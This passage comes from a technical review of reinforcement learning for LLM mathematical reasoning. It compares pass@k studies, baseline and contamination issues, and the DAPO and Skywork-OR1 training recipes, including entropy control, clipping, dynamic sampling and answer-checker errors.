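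A month later, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University reached the opposite conclusion. They tested SimpleRL-Zoo's released versions of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B, along with DAPO's 32-billion-parameter model, using up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models led when there were few samples per problem, but the base models passed them as the number grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 samples. On AIME 2024, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

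Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO in veRL. These are the results on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The decline starts small and grows as training continues, but it did not occur with every algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms, PPO and RLOO finished at 69.2% and Reinforce++ at 69.7%, level with the base model or slightly above it.

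A model can also reach a correct answer by luck, which matters more with hundreds of attempts. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and five of six on AIME 2024. But their Aimeville example, which they present as a correct response, contains two addition errors. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73.

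The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Yue and colleagues did not test Mistral-Small-24B, and Zeng and colleagues stopped at 128 samples. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, also differed, at 1.0 in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and 0.6 in the later study. Yue and colleagues covered more models and benchmarks, so their results are the better guide to what RL usually did in early 2025.

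### The replies up to 2026

Later papers mostly accept that pass@k often falls at large $k$ and argue about what the fall means. (Their titles use RLVR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.)

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) blame diversity collapse on continued training on problems the model can already solve. If one of eight rollouts is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, going from 5 to 20 passes through the data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

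During that run, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number. Chance could explain part of this, since a model with a 0.3% success rate fails 256 times in a row almost half the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no correct rollout and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A fall in overall pass@256 can therefore hide real gains.

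*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how such gains could occur even if RL improves only existing skills. The chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. At 80% per step, a 20-step solution succeeds about 1% of the time, and at 95%, about 36% of the time. Small improvements in familiar steps can thus make a practically unsolvable problem solvable.

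On the other side, Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that a trade-off is unavoidable under certain conditions. The proof treats a model as a mixture of strategies and assumes that RL shifts probability towards those that succeed most often overall. Suppose that strategy A solves 80% of problems, strategy B solves only the other 20%, and the base model picks each half the time. Its pass@1 is 50%, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If RL raises A's share to 99.9%, pass@1 rises to about 80%, but pass@256 falls to about 85% because the model now rarely uses B.

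The trade-off disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. The proof also assumes that each strategy's effectiveness stays fixed, so it leaves out the kind of improvement that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* describes. It explains why pass@k can fall, but doesn't settle whether RL teaches a model anything new.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RL helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer appears but is not the most common. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and found that RL changed the distribution of outputs but not how the models represent arithmetic errors. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the consensus as conditional: RL sharpens what a model can already do, but it may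 produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of the model's competence.

### How weak were the baselines?

Any claim about what RL adds depends on a fair measure of the base model, and some of the baselines in *SimpleRL-Zoo* are implausibly low. After RL on mathematics alone, Mistral-Small-24B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 31.7% to 78.8%. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it rose from 20.2% to 45.0%. Both tests offer four options, so the base model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA-Diamond.

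Although Zeng and colleagues present these gains as generalisation, 8,000 mathematics problems cannot teach a model law or biology, so it must have known much of this already and failed to answer in a form the grader could read. Mistral-Small-24B was also prompted in a format made for Qwen's chat models. Unreadable answers probably affect its mathematics scores and pass@k curve too. If the grader could read only a fifth of the untrained model's responses, 128 samples would amount to about 26 usable attempts. In the main benchmark averages, the base models also always took the most probable token, while the trained models sampled at temperature 1.0.

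The prompt used to test a base model can change the apparent gain from RL by more than half. Liu and colleagues scored the group's January model at 46.6% on five benchmarks. Its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 26.5% with Qwen's chat format and 38.2% with the question alone, so the apparent gain was about 20 points with the first prompt and about 8 with the second.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, RL on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a test set of 500 MATH problems. Correcting the format accounted for all but 8.6 of those 37.6 points.

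RL can improve Qwen models' math scores even when the rewards are wrong. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. Rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Wrong and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. One explanation is that RL reinforced Qwen's existing tendency to reason in Python code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

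Another possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model's rate was 0.0%. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. Qwen models' gains on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence for any RL method, and results from Llama and Mistral models are stronger evidence.

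Liu and colleagues showed that further pretraining can also make a Llama model respond to RL more like Qwen does. Without it, Llama-3.2-3B went from 3.3% to 6.8% on their five benchmarks after RL. With the same RL, a version further pretrained on mathematical text went from 6.0% to 14.8%, and one then also pretrained on questions joined to their answers went from 0.1% to 20.7%.

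## DAPO and Skywork-OR1: keeping long training runs stable

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B to 27.2% on AIME 2024 with GRPO almost unchanged. A team from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research reached 30% in its first GRPO run on the same base model, although DeepSeek had reported 47% for RL on that model. The team then changed the algorithm and reached 50% in half as many update steps as DeepSeek. On 17 March 2025 it released the new method as DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization), with the data and the training code, which runs on veRL. Skywork-OR1, from the Chinese company Kunlun, followed in April and May. Its developers tested several of the same ideas on models that could already reason at length, and some of their results conflict with DAPO's.

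### Entropy collapse and clip-higher

Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. At a given point in a response, where token $v$ has probability $p(v)$, it is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

An even split between two tokens gives an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Some decline in entropy is normal, since RL makes rewarded tokens more probable. In entropy collapse, average entropy falls close to zero early in training. The model then writes nearly the same response every time, which leaves GRPO little to learn from because it relies on differences within a group of responses. *DAPO* reports this collapse in early runs with both PPO and GRPO.

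The team attributed much of the problem to the upper clipping limit. The usual limit of 0.2 would let a token with probability 0.9 rise to 1.08, above the maximum of 1, so it doesn't constrain that token, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain, while unlikely ones, which might start a different line of reasoning, barely increase. In the team's runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2.

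DAPO's remedy, clip-higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28, so the rare token can reach 0.0128. If the token's probability rose by the maximum every round, it would pass 0.5 after 16 rounds instead of 22. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because a looser one would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

### DAPO's other changes

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards prompts that the model always or never solves, and keeps generating until it has a full batch of prompts with mixed results. The discarded prompts have zero advantage, and the always-solved ones become more common as training proceeds, so keeping them would leave less to learn from in each batch and make updates noisier. The team reports that the extra generation hardly affected total training time, because the longest responses determine how long generation takes and the run needed fewer steps.

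DAPO's token-level loss averages over all tokens in a group, so every token counts equally. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response first and then over the responses. In a group with one response of 100 tokens and another of 10,000, GRPO gives each response half the weight, so a token in the long one counts a hundredth as much as a token in the short one. As a result, the model learns little from a good long solution and is only weakly penalized for long stretches of gibberish. With DAPO's loss, the long response gets 99% of the weight.

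The last change concerns responses that run into the length limit. Normally they count as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound and merely unfinished. The team first tried leaving them out of the update (overlong filtering), then added a gradual penalty to the reward for correctness:

$$R_{length}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096}, & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1, & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

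A correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5 for its length, so a correct one still earns 0.5.

The team also removed the KL penalty because it reasoned that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. It collected 17,000 mathematics problems as training data and had a language model rewrite them to have integer answers, which a program can check reliably. One problem originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. In the rewritten version, that answer is expressed as $k - m\sqrt{n}$ and the model must find $k + m + n$, which is 19.

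### How much each change added

These are the scores on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem.

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + overlong filtering | 36% |
| + clip-higher | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + token-level loss | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

Each row adds one change to the row above, so the size of each gain depends on the order. Dynamic sampling accounts for eight of the twenty points, but the team added it last. In a separate comparison, adding it to a baseline setting helped training reach the same accuracy sooner. The one-point gain from token-level loss could be noise on a test of 30 problems. The team valued token-level loss more for making training stable and for a healthier growth in response length.

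The count of update steps in the comparison with DeepSeek leaves out the responses that dynamic sampling generates and discards, so taking half as many steps doesn't mean using half the computation.

### Skywork-OR1: RL on a model that already reasons

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, started from two Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so Skywork-OR1 is not zero RL. Further RL raised the 32-billion-parameter model from 72.9% to 82.2% on AIME 2024 and from 59.0% to 73.3% on AIME 2025, ahead of R1's 79.8% and 70.0%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, its score rose from 57.2% to 63.0%, still below R1's 65.9%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 55.5% to 70.2% on AIME 2024. These scores are far above DAPO's mainly because the starting models were far better.

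The group gathered about 105,000 mathematics problems and 13,700 programming problems. It sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem and dropped the problems that the model always or never solved. For the larger model, this left 37.3% of the mathematics problems. Some of these made no sense. One read "Which number is greater than 0.7" and offered no options, yet the model had given the expected answer at least once. The group suspected that the model had trained on similar problems or that the answer was easy to guess, and used two other language models to screen out such problems.

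Skywork-OR1 also used staged training, with a short length limit first and a longer one later. In a test on the smaller model, raising the limit from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens during training gave the same final accuracy on AIME 2024 as using 16,000 throughout, about 60%, and saved around 100 hours over 1,000 steps.

### One update per batch, or several

Generating responses takes most of the training time. In 1,000 steps of the 32-billion-parameter run, generation took 223 of 309 hours and updates took 27. Making several updates from each batch therefore adds little time. In tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 steps took 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 with four.

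After the first update on a batch, the model is training on responses from an older version of itself, so the data is off-policy. The Skywork-OR1 report compared one, two and four updates per batch, made either by splitting the batch into smaller parts or by going through it repeatedly. With two or four updates, entropy fell almost to zero within a few steps and test scores did not improve consistently. With one, entropy declined gradually, and scores rose more slowly but ended higher.

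Splitting a batch also makes each update noisier, which could have caused the entropy collapse instead. The group therefore ran single-update training with equally small batches. Entropy didn't collapse, and these runs eventually beat the multi-update runs that used the same amount of data per update. Generating four times as many responses per batch did not fix the four-update run. These controls are good evidence that the old data caused the problem, at least for this model.

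Even with one update per batch, training in a system like veRL is only approximately on-policy, because the generation and training engines can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token despite having the same weights.

### Keeping entropy from falling

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the entropy to the training objective. In the Skywork tests, a fixed coefficient for this bonus was very hard to choose. Entropy still collapsed at 0.0001, but at 0.0005 and all larger values tested, it eventually rose sharply and the model broke down. At 0.001, switching to another set of mathematics problems turned a steady decline in entropy into a steady rise.

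He and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with one that adjusts itself. If the measured entropy $e_k$ at step $k$ is below 0.2, the coefficient $c_k$ goes up by 0.005 for the next step, and if it is above 0.2, the coefficient goes down by the same amount. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k, & e_k \le 0.2 \\ 0, & e_k > 0.2 \end{cases}$$

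An entropy of 0.2 is about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 95% and 5%. The adaptive bonus prevented collapse in the four-update run and raised its test scores, but entropy remained unstable, so the group recommends it only for one or two updates per batch. The bonus may matter little with one update per batch, since a single-update run of the 7-billion-parameter model without any bonus reached 69.2% on AIME 2024, close to the released model's 70.2%.

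Sampling temperature also had a large effect. At 0.6, entropy started very low or collapsed within about 100 steps, so the Skywork team trained at 1.0. Like the DAPO team, it dropped the KL penalty. With a weight of 0.001 in the second stage, the penalty pulled the model back towards its starting point and AIME scores barely improved. DeepSeek had used the same weight for R1-Zero, but it regularly replaced the reference model with a newer one.

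### Why the two projects disagree

He and colleagues tried clip-higher on their four-update run. Limits of 0.25 and 0.265 slowed the entropy loss and improved test scores, but at DAPO's value of 0.28, entropy rose sharply and scores did not improve. The projects differed in model size, training data and number of updates, and DAPO began with a base model, so the two papers alone don't show why the results differed.

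*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025), by a group led by Alibaba researchers, tested DAPO's techniques separately. The group trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using ROLL, Alibaba's RL library. For the instruction-tuned models, clip-higher slowed the loss of entropy and improved accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model did best with an upper clipping limit of 0.32, the highest tested, and the 8-billion-parameter model did best with 0.28. At a limit of 0.2, clipping mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often begin a new step in an argument, while at 0.28 it shifted to words such as "is" and "the".

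For base models, however, a higher limit did little for entropy and sometimes reduced accuracy. This seems to conflict with DAPO's results, since DAPO started from a base model. The number of updates per batch may explain the difference. With fresh data and one update, no token's probability has changed since generation, so clipping does nothing. The settings in *Tricks or Traps?* appear to give one update per batch, and the clipping rate for the base models was only about 0.3%. DAPO made 16 updates per batch, so the model had already changed 15 times by the last one, and the limit mattered much more.

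On this reading, clip-higher mainly repairs damage caused by reusing data. The Skywork results are consistent with this, since entropy fell faster with four updates than with one, even with a well-chosen limit. *DAPO* does not report a run of plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B with one update per batch, which would be a useful test. Some of its 20-point gain may therefore come from fixing a problem that its baseline settings had made worse.

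The projects also had different results from leaving truncated responses out of the update. This raised DAPO's score from 30% to 36%, but brought no gain for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model when the test allowed 32,000 tokens. Skywork-OR1 explains the issue by splitting training accuracy into two factors, the share of responses that finish and the accuracy of those that do. If 60% finish and 70% of those are correct, overall accuracy is 42%. Raising the share that finish to 90% lifts overall accuracy to 63% without any better reasoning. In the first 100 steps of one Skywork run with an 8,000-token limit, shorter responses accounted for most of the improvement, while accuracy among finished responses fell.

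The researchers tried to prevent this by excluding truncated responses from both the update and the group average. Accuracy among finished responses rose, but with no penalty for failing to finish, more and more responses ran over the limit and overall accuracy fell. When truncation was penalised, the model learned to write more concisely, and it still improved when the limit was later raised.

Liu and colleagues found that overlong filtering clearly helped at a response limit of 8,000 tokens but helped much less at 20,000, where most truncated responses were repetitive text that never ended. The result at 8,000 is compatible with Skywork's, since a gain under a tight limit can disappear when the test allows longer responses. The result at 20,000 is harder to reconcile with DAPO's six-point gain, because DAPO's final recipe had a limit of 20,480.

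### Is dynamic sampling worth its cost?

Dynamic sampling, which gave the largest single gain in DAPO's table, has the weakest support from later tests. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) used veRL to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, the number game from TinyZero. Dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step and did not improve accuracy. DAPO without it did best on general benchmarks, scoring 53.3% on GSM8K word problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, 50.3% for PPO and 48.4% before training.

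Lian suggests that dynamic sampling can remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the model to learn from inferior ones. But DAPO's rule drops a prompt along with all its responses, so it can't remove the correct ones and keep the rest. The measured result still counts against dynamic sampling, though it comes from one small model and one narrow task.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They prove that dynamic sampling multiplies the average advantages of correct and wrong responses by different factors. Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and writes $G$ responses to it. Dynamic sampling in effect divides the average advantage of a correct response by $1-p^{G-1}$, the chance that at least one of the other responses is wrong. For a wrong response, the divisor is $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$, the chance that at least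 one of the others is correct. With $p$ = 0.1 and $G$ = 8, this multiplies the advantage by about 1.00 for correct responses and 1.92 for wrong ones. They conclude that on hard prompts the model learns to avoid its mistakes more than it learns to repeat its rare successes.

The formulas are correct, but they don't support the conclusion. In this example, 48% of wrong responses are in groups with no correct response, where every advantage is zero. Removing those groups leaves 52% of the wrong responses and raises the average size of their advantages 1.92-fold, so their total effect is unchanged. Filling the batch with new prompts then scales up correct and wrong responses by the same factor.

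The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. They test DA3PO, which doubles the advantage of correct responses whenever fewer than half the group is correct. The figures are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO | DAPO | DA3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.7% | 41.5% | 46.9% |

The extra weight on rare successes helped both models. But Gan and colleagues did not run DAPO without dynamic sampling, so they cannot show that dynamic sampling does harm. DAPO beat GRPO by only 0.9 and 3.8 points on the two models, compared with 20 points in the original results, though these models were smaller and the runs allowed only 4,000 tokens per response.

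Liu and colleagues found that token-level loss improved accuracy for base models, while GRPO's original averaging usually worked better for instruction-tuned models. They combined token-level loss with one other change, dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. In a group with one correct response out of 16, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +3.87. If half of all responses in the batch are correct, the batch's standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantage falls to about +1.88, so a nearly uniform group no longer produces an outsized update. On the base models, this combination beat both GRPO and full DAPO. The result shows that DAPO's full set of changes is not always necessary, although Liu and colleagues were testing their own proposal and all the models came from one family.

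### Faulty answer checkers

All these methods depend on a program that marks answers correctly. He et al. compared five mathematics checkers, including those supplied with veRL and PRIME. The veRL checker accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than Math-Verify, the checker they chose. PRIME's checker sometimes stalled, and one from Qwen2.5 could drop an exponent, reading $a^2$ as $a$. PRIME's system for testing code also marked some correct programs as wrong.

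Such mistakes can have a large effect on a single prompt. If a checker accepts one of 16 wrong answers, GRPO gives that answer the same advantage, +3.87, as a rare correct one. Projects that use the same library can share a faulty checker, and comparing their scores would not reveal it. DAPO avoids most of this problem by using integer answers.

Occasional errors in reference answers may do little harm. When He and colleagues added hard problems whose reference answers might be wrong, training progressed slightly more slowly at first, but the difference over the first 900 steps was negligible.
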